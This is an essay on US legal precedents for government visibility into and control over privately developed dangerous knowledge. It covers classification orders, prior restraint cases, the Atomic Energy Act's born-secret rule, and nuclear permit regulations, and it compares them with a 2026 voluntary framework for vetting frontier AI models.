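# Precedents for State Oversight of Privately Developed Dangerous Knowledge: Nuclear Secrecy, Cryptography Review and Frontier AI

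## Why ordinary secrecy law does not reach private research

The United States government keeps most of its national security secrets through classification. An authorised official decides what information must stay secret, under rules the President sets by executive order. The system developed around the government's own files, and it binds people who accepted security obligations in return for access to those files.

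In the twentieth century, physicists, inventors, journalists and university mathematicians with no government job produced work on nuclear weapons and codes that officials wanted to see, and sometimes to suppress. Classification gave those officials little help, so they used permits and contracts, a special statute for nuclear information, a court order against a magazine, secrecy orders on patents, export rules, and a voluntary review of academic papers.

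A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its staff do research outside government that may be relevant to cyberattacks or weapons, so officials must ask, as they once did with the physicists and mathematicians, what the state can learn about this work and what it can stop.

### Visibility and control

Visibility is the state's ability to learn what a private party has developed. It is separate from control, which is the state's power to prevent people from publishing, sharing, selling or using private knowledge.

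In the early years of nuclear fission research, the US government knew about the work but left scientists to decide what to publish. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* recounts that in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard and others began pressing their colleagues to hold back papers on fission, for fear that Nazi Germany would use them. The government already had a committee coordinating fission work, and the scientists discussed the papers with it. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they felt necessary; the government would do nothing. The scientists withheld several papers, including one with a measurement showing that carbon, in the form of graphite, would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and abandoned graphite for the rest of the war.

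Six years later Congress created the opposite arrangement. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the state legal control over private weapons research but no visibility into it. Under the Act, a private physicist who works out a weapon principle at home holds secret information from that moment, even if no official knows the work exists.

A recent arrangement for AI resembles the voluntary nuclear secrecy of 1940 more than the legal controls of 1946. Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) describes a voluntary framework, signed in June 2026, that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release. The order expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Officials could therefore learn that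 a model is dangerous but have no power under the order to hold it back. They could still repair vulnerable systems before the model is released.

Any mechanism of this kind can be described by what triggers it, what the state learns and how early, what it can stop, and how it fails. The trigger may be an official's decision, a filed application, or the mere existence of the information. The mechanism can fail because nobody reports the work, a court refuses to help, or the information has already spread.

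### The ownership test

Ordinary classification applies only under narrow conditions. *Executive Order 13526* (White House, 2009), which President Obama signed, still sets the rules. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives body that supervises classification, cited the order as its authority in a notice on appeals of 17 August (ISOO, 2026), and its announcements through the autumn of 2026 mention no replacement.

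An official may classify information under the order only if four conditions hold together:

- The official has authority to classify, which comes from the President or by written delegation.
- The information falls into one of eight listed categories.
- The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.
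- The information belongs to the United States government, was "produced by or for" it, or is under its control.

The last condition, government ownership, production or control, excludes private research. The subject categories are broad and include cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. Suppose a mathematician with no government funding finds a way to break a widely used cipher. The subject fits, and an official with full authority to classify could easily describe the damage. The official still cannot classify the result, because the government does not own it, did not commission it and does not control it. The order also defines "information" as only knowledge that meets this last condition, so the mathematician's proof does not count as information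 under the order.

The words "by or for" extend the system somewhat beyond the civil service. A contractor, licensee or grantee may produce something that seems to need classification without having the authority to classify it. That person must protect the material and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. This gives the state some visibility into outside work, but only where it already has a relationship with the person doing it. The order's penalties, which include reprimands, suspension, removal and loss of access to classified information, apply to government staff, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. They do not reach a private researcher who has no such relationship with the government.

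Much the same is true of derivative classification, which covers new material that restates or incorporates an existing secret. It accounts for nearly all classification by volume. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, reports 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year with data. An engineer who builds on classified data can therefore produce a classified design, even at a private firm, but if the engineer reaches the same design from textbooks, no secret has been copied and the ownership test applies again.

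The White House's earlier *Executive Order 12065* (1978), signed by President Carter, excluded private work in plainer words. Under paragraph 1-603, if a product of non-government research and development neither incorporated nor revealed classified information to which its developer had prior access, officials could not classify it "until and unless the government acquires a proprietary interest in the product". The rule therefore did not protect developers whose work drew on such information, and the government could remove the protection from other work by buying a stake in it.

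Carter's order, Executive Order No. 12065, lasted less than four years. President Reagan revoked it on 2 April 1982, according to a later printing of the order. His replacement, Executive Order 12356, kept the rule that officials may not classify basic scientific research with no clear relation to national security, but dropped paragraph 1-603, on private research. The White House's 2009 order also has the basic research rule but no equivalent of 1-603.

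The change usually makes no difference, since research that the government neither owns nor controls fails today's test anyway. It may matter in borderline cases. Carter's wording depended on a proprietary interest, which is fairly definite. The 2009 order depends partly on "control", which is not in its list of definitions. If a company gives an agency an unpublished paper for comment, an official could argue that the agency's copy is now under government control. The company would answer that lending a document does not transfer the knowledge in it, and it seems to have the stronger argument, since it still has its own copy and the people who wrote it. But an author deciding whether to show work to the government voluntarily has reason to want the point settled first.

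Both orders leave room for statutes that go further. Carter's paragraph ended by stating that it did not affect the patent secrecy law, which lets the government forbid inventors to disclose their inventions. Both orders also leave the Atomic Energy Act untouched. Quist explains that information can be Restricted Data under that Act without an official's decision and without the government owning or controlling it. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) examined both laws and the dispute over academic cryptography. It noted that private inventors, whom military reviewers called "John Does", could still be forbidden to disclose their inventions despite paragraph 1-603.

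Criminal law does little to fill the gap. The Espionage Act of 1917 punishes people who pass on information relating to the national defence, and it does not mention classification. Courts have nonetheless looked at whether the government itself kept the information closely guarded. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), a federal appeals court threw out the espionage conviction of a man who had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for Germany, largely from newspapers, magazines and other open sources, because the armed forces had not tried to keep the material secret. Under that reasoning, the Act is a poor fit for private research that the government has never held, and any prosecution would come after the disclosure.

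### Prior restraint

An official who cannot classify a private paper can still ask a court to forbid its publication. Lawyers call such an order a prior restraint because it stops speech before publication, whereas a criminal penalty comes after. American courts are far more hostile to prior restraints than to criminal penalties, even though a prison sentence is harsher, partly because the procedures differ. A prosecutor has to prove a case beyond reasonable doubt, usually to a jury, about words that are already public. A judge who grants an injunction acts on a prediction of harm, sometimes within hours, and if the prediction is wrong, the public may never learn what was withheld.

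The Supreme Court limited the government's power to block publication in advance in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near published a Minneapolis weekly, *The Saturday Press*, which accused local officials of protecting gangsters and was viciously antisemitic. A state law allowed judges to shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a court shut down Near's after nine issues. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. Chief Justice Hughes reasoned that officials who felt wronged could sue for libel, and that requiring a publisher to satisfy a judge before printing again was censorship.

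Hughes allowed for exceptions, and one of them has shaped later arguments about secrets. In wartime, he wrote, nobody would question that a government might prevent publication of "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". The remark was not necessary to the decision, since Near had written about policemen. But it describes a particular kind of danger, in which an enemy who reads the sailing date can sink the ship with no further research and little delay.

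Forty years later the government tried to bring a case within that exception. On 13 June 1971 *The New York Times* began to publish extracts from a classified Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, known as the Pentagon Papers, which the analyst Daniel Ellsberg had copied. The government sought injunctions against the *Times* and then *The Washington Post*. Unlike private research, the history had been written by the government's own people and classified by its own officials. Even so, on 30 June, in *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint.

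The Court's joint opinion was only a few paragraphs long, and all nine justices also wrote separately, so lawyers have had to look for a test in the individual opinions. The phrase they quote most is from Justice Stewart, who believed that publishing some of the documents would harm the national interest but could not say that it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Justice Brennan stayed closer to *Near*, requiring the government to prove that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause something like the loss of a transport already at sea. He left open whether modern armaments might justify suppressing, even in peacetime, information that would set off a nuclear holocaust.

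Publishing scientific and technical work does not clearly meet Stewart's standard of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The harm may well be irreparable, since nobody can unpublish a method, but directness and immediacy are harder to show. A reader of a paper on bomb design or codebreaking usually still needs materials, equipment, skill and time, so a judge can fairly ask how much the paper contributed. The government's best reply is that the troopship is the wrong comparison, because a restraint should require less certainty of harm when the possible loss is a city rather than one ship. *Near* and the Pentagon Papers case do not settle that argument.

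The government also has to know what a publisher is about to print before it can ask a judge for an injunction. In 1971 it found out only when the *Times* published the first installment. If the *Times* had printed everything that day, there would have been little left to restrain.

Justice White, whose opinion Stewart joined, was confident that the disclosures would do substantial damage. He still voted against the injunctions because he thought they were unjustified, at least without "express and appropriately limited congressional authorization for prior restraints" in such circumstances. Congress had passed criminal laws to protect defence secrets, which he suggested prosecutors might use after publication, but it had not given the government power to block publication in a case like this one. Justice Marshall added that in 1917 Congress had refused to give the President a wartime power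 over publication.

White's reasoning gives the government a stronger position where Congress has authorised such an order. Congress had already done so for nuclear weapons information, and in 1979 government lawyers relied on the Atomic Energy Act to obtain an injunction against the magazine *The Progressive*.

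## How the Atomic Energy Act makes information secret from birth

Physicists began the secrecy that Congress later wrote into the Atomic Energy Act. In 1939, Szilard and his colleagues promoted a plan in which physicists would submit fission papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but ask the editors to delay printing them. The editors of the major journals and most of the American and British physicists in the field agreed. According to Quist, the plan still failed that year, partly because of trouble communicating with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, and partly because some American scientists saw no need for it.

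The Americans went ahead with a voluntary halt to publication in April 1940. In June, at the suggestion of the physicist Gregory Breit, the National Research Council set up a committee to control the publication of research with military significance. Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium, which read fission papers before the journals printed them. The reviewers sent sensitive papers to a few researchers and kept them out of print, on the understanding that the journals would eventually publish them under their original dates. One withheld paper, by L. A. Turner of Princeton, explained how to make plutonium by bombarding uranium-238 with neutrons in a reactor. Quist thinks publishing it might have shown German scientists an easier route to bomb material.

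The reviewers who withheld fission papers protected the content of each one, but the absence of all of them showed that the subject mattered. In early 1942 a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, was a candidate for a Stalin Prize for helping to discover that uranium can fission spontaneously. A referee advised against the award because foreign scientists had shown no interest in the result. According to the historian David Holloway, quoted by the House Committee on Government Operations, Flyorov then searched the American and British journals, found nothing on fission, and noticed that Fermi, Szilard, Teller and other leading physicists had stopped publishing. He concluded that American fission research was now secret, and wrote to Stalin urging immediate work on a uranium bomb. In October Igor Kurchatov agreed to lead a Soviet project. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed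 to that decision, but Flyorov's inference was correct.

### From dissemination to control

Senator Brien McMahon introduced the first draft of the Atomic Energy Act on 20 December 1945. Prominent nuclear scientists feared that the War Department would keep its wartime controls in peacetime, and the draft largely addressed their concerns. Its section on information was titled "Dissemination of Information".

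The draft would have let basic science circulate freely, including theoretical knowledge and "all results capable of accomplishment". It treated the methods of accomplishing those results as "related technical information", which a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission could restrict within the terms of the Espionage Act. This distinction would have been hard to apply. The graphite measurement that physicists withheld in 1940 was a result in basic physics, but a reactor designer could also use it to decide which material to use.

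McMahon's committee abandoned the distinction during almost four months of hearings and closed meetings. Early in 1946, news broke of Soviet espionage against atomic projects in the United States and Canada. Secretary of War Robert Patterson also told the committee that the Espionage Act did not stop people from passing on information of military value "that is discovered or developed by private persons".

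In April the committee renamed the section "Control of Information" and deleted the declaration supporting free dissemination. It replaced the two kinds of information with one protected category, Restricted Data. Its members did not expect the protection to last, and their report described the secrets as largely "secrets of nature", which other nations could and would discover. Many members of the House wanted a stricter law. They proposed a ban on declassifying military information and a rule requiring a unanimous Commission vote for each release. A motion to send the bill back to committee failed by only nine votes. The President signed the Act on 1 August 1946.

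The Commission took over the wartime project in January 1947 and had hundreds of thousands of documents to review. It did not release any substantial amount of information for more than a year. In August 1948 it opened most research in the physical and biological sciences, but it kept its restrictions on weapons, the fission process and the heaviest elements. In practice nobody could do unclassified work on uranium, plutonium or reactors.

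People later called such information "born secret" or "born classified". In a study for the House Committee on Government Operations, Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, found that the Commission relied on this idea from 1946 until the agency's abolition in 1975 but almost never used the words. The Commission believed it made no difference whether information arose in a government project or "in the mind of a private citizen working in his own home".

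### What the 1954 Act covers

In February 1954 President Eisenhower asked Congress to loosen the law so that private companies could develop nuclear power and allies could receive some nuclear information. Congress wrote a new statute but left its approach to secrecy largely as it was. Under the definition, which lawyers cite as 42 U.S.C. 2014(y), Restricted Data means "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

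- the design, manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, which is chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy.

The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. It does not mention who produced the data. As Quist explains, the Act empowers officials to remove information from the category but not to add it.

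Restricted Data stays secret unless officials declassify it under Section 142. The Commission must review the data continuously and declassify whatever can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The 1946 test was stricter, allowing release only if publication would not adversely affect defence and security. For data mainly about the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must also agree, and the President settles any dispute. The two agencies can instead move such data into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name but which military staff can see with their ordinary clearances.

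The main criminal provision, 42 U.S.C. 2274, applies to anyone who has Restricted Data, "lawfully or unlawfully", and communicates, transmits or discloses it to any person. In 1980, the offence had two grades, depending on the speaker's state of mind. A person who intended to injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation could go to prison for life. A person who had only "reason to believe" that someone would use the data that way faced up to ten years. A separate section applies to people with authorised access, such as government scientists, who commit an offence if they knowingly pass Restricted Data to an unauthorised person, whether or not they expect harm. In 1980, the penalty for that offence was only a fine of up to $2,500.

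The government can also act before a disclosure. Under 42 U.S.C. 2280, the Attorney General may ask a court for an injunction when the Commission judges that someone has violated the Act or is about to. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice White had found no such authority from Congress. But section 2280 does not mention publication, and neither does the criminal provision that an injunction would usually enforce. In 1979 Judge Robert Warren read that provision's words "communicates, transmits or discloses" to include printing an article in a magazine.

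A request from officials has usually been enough. In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. Quist recounts that the magazine removed several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed.

The Commission can also subpoena witnesses, and the Attorney General can ask a court to punish those who refuse to comply. A subpoena helps officials learn more about work they already suspect, but it is of little use against someone whose name they do not know.

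### The duty to report inventions

The government learns about private atomic inventions mainly through section 151 of the Act, in its chapter on patents. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, anyone who makes an invention or discovery useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy must send the Commission a report with "a complete description" of it. The Energy Department now receives these reports. Inventors don't have to file one if they describe the invention in a patent application within the reporting period, but the head of the patent office must notify the department of such applications and give it access to them. The government must keep what it receives confidential, with some exceptions.

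The inventor has 180 days from when she first discovers or has reason to believe that the invention is useful for these purposes. In 1954 the period was 90 days from that moment or from the completion of the invention, whichever was later. Congress lengthened it in 1961 and removed two clauses that specifically named inventions useful in atomic weapons. The remaining general words probably still cover weapon inventions, because a weapon uses special nuclear material and another part of section 151 describes weapons in those terms.

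The congressional report on the 1954 bill, which the House Committee on Government Operations reprints, explained that these provisions would keep the Commission "fully and currently aware of all technology in the field of atomic energy". The duty applies to people with no contract, clearance or government money, whether or not the invention is Restricted Data. It therefore covers private researchers whom ordinary classification does not cover.

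Section 151 depends on inventors to report their own inventions. Someone who has never heard of the duty will not comply with it, and officials have no routine way to notice a missing report. The 1954 Act included criminal penalties for violations with no specific penalty, which seem to cover a failure to report, and a court can order a person to comply with any provision of the Act. Both remedies require the government to find the inventor first. The 180-day deadline is also long enough for an author to write and publish a paper, and for it to spread around the world, before any report is due.

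### A physicist working alone

Suppose a physicist has no security clearance and has never worked for the government. Using textbooks and her own calculations, she works out a principle of nuclear weapon design that is not in the open literature.

The Energy Department reads the Act to mean that her idea is Restricted Data as soon as she has it, because it concerns weapon design and nobody has declassified it. She also cannot own it as she could another invention. The department told the House Committee on Government Operations in 1980 that the Act allows no private proprietary interest in weapon design information, and section 151 forbids a patent on anything useful only in an atomic weapon. She may apparently keep her notes, since department witnesses told the committee that no statute prohibits mere possession of Restricted Data. Quist is less sure and suggests that a person could create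 such data and then lose the right to possess it because they lack a clearance.

The researcher probably has to report the idea within 180 days. The duty covers discoveries as well as inventions, so it can apply even if she has built nothing. She might argue that an abstract principle is not yet "useful", as the Act requires, but nobody will decide that for her unless she asks. Even if she files a report, the Act does not require her to wait for an answer before publishing. In 1980, Department of Energy witnesses conceded that they could not make private researchers submit their work for clearance.

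Under Section 2274, she seems to be within the law if she explains the principle to a trusted colleague without meaning to help another country and with no reason to expect that the idea will reach one. A journal article is riskier because foreign weapons designers read journals, so a prosecutor could argue that she had reason to believe they would use her work. She could reply that the statute's phrase "will be utilized" requires more than a possibility that the data will be used to cause harm. Representative Paul McCloskey, in his additional views on the committee's report, wrote that Justice Department and FBI officials had little hope of convicting private citizens under this wording. But if the Justice Department learned of the article in time, it could seek an injunction without waiting for a trial.

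She also has no reliable way to find out whether her idea is secret. If a search of the literature turns up nothing, the idea may be new, or officials may have kept it secret for decades. If she finds something similar in print, it may have been published without authorization, so she cannot assume that the government has declassified it. In 1980 the department's security rules barred government weapons experts from publicly confirming or denying the accuracy of published articles on weapon design. She can send her work to the department and ask, which would probably settle the question but would also give officials the information they need to stop her.

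### The dispute over private work

The Commission's lawyers saw that the definition might cause trouble outside government laboratories, and in the summer of 1947 they discussed its scope with the Justice Department. Attorney General Tom Clark replied in a formal letter that he found "considerable indication" that Congress meant to cover all atomic development, "whether under government sponsorship or otherwise". He admitted that applying the law to private work would be difficult, and suggested that Congress could remove the doubt by adding the words "whatever the source or origin". The Commission passed his letter to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the Commission, and nothing further happened.

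There is a fair case for Clark's reading, since "all data" has no stated limit and the senators had heard Patterson's warning about private work before they wrote the phrase. But control over a citizen's own ideas is a drastic power for Congress to grant by implication, and Congress did not add Clark's words when it rewrote the law in 1954. In the 1960s the Commission tried to settle the question with a regulation on private data, but never issued it.

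Companies and engineers objected instead that the definition covered civilian power as well as bombs. At hearings in 1953, the Commission's director of classification explained that reactor information was born classified because reactors can produce material for weapons and navies could use nuclear fuel for propulsion. He accepted that the Commission should release at least as much as other nations had published.

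Oscar Ruebhausen, who chaired a New York bar committee on atomic energy, wanted to reverse the presumption of secrecy. He complained that atomic data stayed secret until the Commission met an "almost impossible burden" of proving its release harmless. He proposed that all atomic data should be "born free", with two exceptions. Congress would list categories, such as weapons data, that stayed secret automatically, and the Commission could withhold other data if it found that publication would do harm. Under this plan, a private weapons idea would still have been secret from birth, but a private reactor idea would have been free until officials found a reason to restrict it.

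Congress did not adopt the proposal in the 1954 Act. It also dropped a clause in the House bill under which Restricted Data would have lost its status after three years unless officials specifically found that it still needed protection.

In 1956 a panel on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, led by Robert McKinney, advised Congress to limit the born secret rule to weapons and to take all reactor technology out of Restricted Data. Ordinary defence classification could then protect any military applications. The panel reasoned that other countries now had their own nuclear capabilities, and that automatic secrecy delayed information the industry needed quickly.

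K. E. Fields, the Commission's general manager, replied that much atomic information was already free from the start, because new work in a subject the Commission had declassified was not born classified. He also objected that the panel's plan would take decisions away from a civilian agency by letting the Defense Department decide whether the reactor technology it developed had military uses. The Commission held that the existing rules had not interfered with its duty to encourage peaceful development.

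Critics continued to argue that secrecy was holding back reactor research. V. Lawrence Parsegian, a professor of nuclear engineering, told Congress in 1957 that only a "favored few" could learn the state of reactor technology, so only they could improve it. He cited how few patentable ideas had come from classified reactor work. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, testified that colleges could teach advanced students only basic knowledge and material they knew to be declassified. He said outsiders could not tell what had been declassified, so they did not dare to publish an original thought.

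This testimony is plausible, but it does not measure how much research the country lost. Parsegian himself blamed the lack of patentable ideas partly on the Act's unusual patent rules. Still, Fields had not answered Kenyon's point, because a declassified subject is of limited use to researchers who cannot tell where it ends. Congress did not change the definition, which still covers the use of special nuclear material to produce energy, although the Commission and its successors have declassified much of the information it covers.

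### The current regulations

For half a century, no published regulation set out how officials should classify and declassify Restricted Data. The Energy Department issued the first in 1998. The rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (10 CFR Part 1045). The department revised them in 2018, through a final rule of the same name, because changes in legislation and policy had made parts of them outdated. It changed Part 1045 again shortly before 9 July 2026.

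The 1998 regulations would have given the physicist some guidance, since they listed 14 areas of information that officials should presume unclassified and six that they should presume classified, unless specific criteria indicated otherwise. Officials were also not to classify information if they had significant doubt about the need. Quist doubts that the Act permits this approach. He argues that if the Act makes information secret at birth, an official can only decide whether the information fits the definition and, if so, whether to declassify it.

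Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data* (2013), the department could classify information produced outside a government contract only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy made the decision in writing, and they could not delegate it. The department then had to publish a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, worded to protect both national security and the private party's interests. The 2013 text predates the last two revisions, so a researcher would have to check it against the current rules.

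This procedure is hard to reconcile with the born secret doctrine, under which the physicist's idea is secret without anyone deciding that it is. Perhaps the department will not enforce the Act against private work until a senior official has signed a determination. Or the signature may only confirm a status that the idea had from the start, in which case the physicist could break the law before any official had heard of her. The department first used the procedure on 26 June 2001, when the Secretary determined that certain privately generated information about SILEX, a laser process for separating isotopes, was Restricted Data.

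## Permits and contracts for companies doing nuclear research

The Energy Department's procedure for SILEX deals with private research one case at a time. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission tried to write a general regulation covering all private companies and citizens doing sensitive nuclear work, but gave up after five years of drafting.

Until then the Commission had relied on agreements. Companies worked on its projects under contracts that bound them to its rules on classification and security. Hewlett concluded in his study for the House Committee on Government Operations that contracts and similar agreements kept all the Restricted Data produced in the 1950s under the Commission's control. For some years the Commission's lawyers did not have to deal with a company that produced such data without an agreement.

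### The access permit

The 1954 Act allowed companies that were not contractors to see Restricted Data for their own commercial projects, mainly power reactors. A company with an access permit under Part 25 of the Commission's regulations could read secret technical data in the categories the permit covered. In return, it agreed in writing to follow the Commission's security rules and to keep the data from any employee the government had not yet investigated. Mary Cheh, a law professor whose 1980 article the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted, noted that a company also risked losing its information if the government revoked the permit.

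An ordinary permit gave the Commission control over the data it had shared, but very little information about the company's own research. In 1960 the Commission's staff acknowledged that under the existing rules they did not take a company's proprietary information or "receive reports concerning the private activity". They could accept this because power reactor technology raised mostly commercial questions, such as whether American firms would win the world market.

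The Commission excluded more dangerous subjects from Part 25, which gave no access to data on nuclear weapons, naval reactors, or gaseous diffusion, the process the United States used to enrich uranium. According to Hewlett, this exclusion was at first enough to prevent any significant private research in those fields.

The Energy Department still issues access permits, now under Part 725 of its regulations. Eligible applicants include individuals, companies, universities and state governments (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). Under the permit terms in the same regulations, the department gives up certain patent rights it might otherwise claim in inventions arising from access to its data. Permit holders must obey the Atomic Energy Act and the department's rules, including those on helping foreign nuclear programmes.

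### Companies that wanted no government data

In 1960 several American companies asked to begin research on the gas centrifuge. The centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed, so that the heavier uranium-238 moves outward and the uranium-235, which can fuel a bomb, collects nearer the centre. Gaseous diffusion required enormous plants that were hard to hide, but if centrifuges worked well, a country might produce bomb material cheaply in small, easily hidden buildings.

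The US government had tried to keep centrifuges from other countries even when the machines were poor. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that in 1954 American officials stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil. With those centrifuges, Brazil would have needed many years to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, but the State Department still considered the sale contrary to American interests.

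The Commission found it harder to refuse American companies. Private firms in Western Europe had done much of the recent centrifuge research, and a refusal would have put American firms at a disadvantage when the government wanted them to lead the world market. So the staff proposed adding centrifuges to the access permit system, on stricter terms. In exchange for the Commission's secret centrifuge data, a company would give the Commission all the technical data it produced and license the government to use any resulting invention for its own purposes. The licence would be non-exclusive, so the company could also license others, and the government would pay royalties.

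These terms would have let the Commission see what companies were doing, which an ordinary permit did not, but only if the companies applied. The staff pointed out that a firm might not want the Commission's data. Such a firm would have no reason to seek a permit, and without one it would owe the government no licence and no data beyond the invention reports that section 151 required. The Commission had particular reason to watch a firm confident enough to build centrifuges without help.

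In November 1960 the staff proposed applying the centrifuge terms to every company in the field, whether or not it wanted government data. The Commission published the amendment for comment on 13 December. Several companies asked why their work needed to be classified and whether the Commission should have rights to their technical data. The Commission responded by clarifying that the terms applied "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired". The amended Part 25 took effect on 20 April 1961.

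This requirement formally closed the gap, but it was odd to demand an access permit from a company that wanted no access, and the Commission did not explain its reasoning. Hewlett inferred that the Commission expected private centrifuge research to inevitably produce Restricted Data, bringing the company under the rules. If so, the Commission's authority came from the statutory definition of Restricted Data and no longer depended on giving the company something in exchange.

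### Part 26 and Private Restricted Data

By the autumn of 1963 the Commission's classification staff doubted that the amended rule was enough. A few companies had contracts abroad to develop and manufacture nuclear devices that seemed to fall outside the topics in Part 25. Others were developing equipment for purposes unrelated to nuclear energy that could also help someone make bomb material or weapons. The simplest answer was to declassify the non-nuclear uses, but the staff feared this would help weapons spread. Many of the engineers had worked on secret Commission projects, and declassification might encourage their former colleagues to take ideas to private industry too.

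The staff instead proposed a new regulation, Part 26, for Restricted Data that private companies generated or that came from abroad. Anyone who wanted to pass on such data would need a permit, which the Commission would grant if it saw no danger to the common defence and security. In the draft that reached the commissioners in July 1964, the staff made the agency's legal position plain for the first time by applying the definition of Restricted Data to information that anyone generated, including people who had never worked on a government nuclear project.

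The staff also wanted to remove centrifuges from Part 25. The Commission's own contractors had by then made much more progress than the private companies, and the staff thought it prudent to stop sharing the results. Companies could have continued their own centrifuge research under Part 26, but they would have received no secret data from the Commission and would still have needed its permission to share their own data.

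The staff considered going further by forbidding private people to give or receive any centrifuge data. They rejected the idea because it would have raised "in the sharpest focus" the question of whether the government was taking property without due process and compensation.

Before publishing Part 26, the Commission showed it privately to the Atomic Industrial Forum, which represented the major electric utilities and nuclear equipment manufacturers. The Forum's officials raised practical objections, not constitutional ones. They feared that a company seeking permission to share its data would have to give the Commission a lot of proprietary information, which in their experience the Commission did not always keep from competitors. They also disliked the draft's term "Non-Part 25 Restricted Data" and asked for specific categories.

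In December 1964 the staff produced a version that defined five categories and used the name Private Restricted Data. A new section recognised patents and provided for reasonable royalties when the government used a company's invention. Royalties would not help a company whose unpatented methods had leaked to a rival, but one member reported that the Forum's participants were "very much pleased" with the changes.

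### Barrett's doubts and Parks's reply

The commissioners approved this version on 26 March 1965, on condition that the staff discuss the commission's legal authority with the Justice Department. Wayne Barrett, a lawyer in the department's Office of Legal Counsel, was not convinced that the Act applied to private data or authorised the regulation. He accepted that the definition and the criminal provisions, taken on their own, could be read that way. But he thought Congress would have mentioned a step as drastic as controlling private data in the opening sections of the Act, where it gave its reasons for the other domestic controls.

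In September Barrett sent the Commission a draft letter that went through the provisions on which it relied:

- **Section 141** makes it the Commission's policy to control the dissemination of Restricted Data. Barrett read this as a statement of policy that granted no power.
- **Section 145(a)** requires contractors and licensees to keep Restricted Data from people whom the government has not investigated. To Barrett, this implied that the Commission could not control dissemination where there was no contract or licence.
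- **Section 145(b)** forbids the Commission to "permit any individual to have access" to Restricted Data before an investigation. Barrett thought this only stopped the Commission from disclosing data itself. In five other sections, Congress had expressly prohibited other people from doing things without the Commission's authorisation.
- **Section 161(i)** allows regulations to protect Restricted Data that a person receives "in connection with any activity authorized pursuant to this Act". Barrett read it as limited to people with a contractual relationship.
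- **Sections 224 to 227** set criminal penalties. Barrett considered them aimed at treasonable conduct and conspiracies, and therefore doubtful authority for a permit system.

Franklin Parks, the Commission's legal expert on Part 25, admitted that these arguments had "substantial merit" but replied that Barrett had taken each provision out of its historical setting. In 1945 and 1946 the public and Congress had been determined to protect the secret of the bomb, and the Act made the common defence and security its paramount objective. Parks argued that the sections on information should be read together as means to that objective. On this view, security investigations were one way to carry out the policy in section 141, and the fact that they applied to contractors did not show that the Commission lacked power over anyone else.

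Parks relied on section 161(p), a general power to make regulations that carry out the purposes of the Act, and did not defend section 161(i) as a basis for Part 26. Breaking a rule made under 161(i) could bring severe criminal penalties, while breaking one made under 161(p) carried none. Parks did not dispute Barrett's view of the criminal sections. Hewlett judged that Parks had not strictly refuted Barrett's arguments, but had given the regulation a historical context in which its authority looked better.

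Barrett had the stronger case on the text. Cheh later pointed to section 146(b), which Hewlett does not list among the provisions in Barrett's letter. The section denies the Commission any power to restrict the dissemination of information "other than as granted by this or any other law". The Commission had opposed it in 1954 because it seemed intended to take away implied authority, but Congress enacted it anyway. Parks had to rely on implied authority because the Act did not expressly mention a permit system for private data. Cheh also found that Congress had added the general rule-making power in 1953 to give the Commission only the ordinary powers of an administrative agency.

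Parks nevertheless made progress with the Justice Department. After a series of meetings in 1966, its officials concluded that the regulation would be adequate if the Commission deleted the references to criminal penalties. The Commission's staff considered asking Congress for clearer authority, but in March 1967 they instead presented another revision, which replaced the criminal penalties with a reference to injunctions.

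### Precise rules and vague ones

The Commission published the proposal for comment in the spring of 1967. The most detailed criticism came from the New York City Bar Association's committee on atomic energy, which noted that the Act did not state whether its automatic secrecy applied to people with no government connection. Legislators had not clearly faced the question because important private nuclear research began only after Congress passed the 1954 Act. The committee called the definition's unlimited wording "fragile support" for such a restriction on private individuals.

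The committee also thought the regulation unconstitutional. It argued that the First Amendment protected people who wanted to investigate and publish their own ideas, both from prior restraint and from later punishment. Even where speech created a clear and present danger, the government had to restrict it as narrowly as possible, and the committee believed Part 26 did not. It also argued that criminal enforcement would deprive people of liberty and property without due process, in violation of the Fifth Amendment. The American Civil Liberties Union also called the Commission's claim a prior restraint. Parks had reached the opposite conclusion in 1965. He described the limits on speech and property as a reasonable use of sovereign power for the common defence, and said the government would not have to pay for them.

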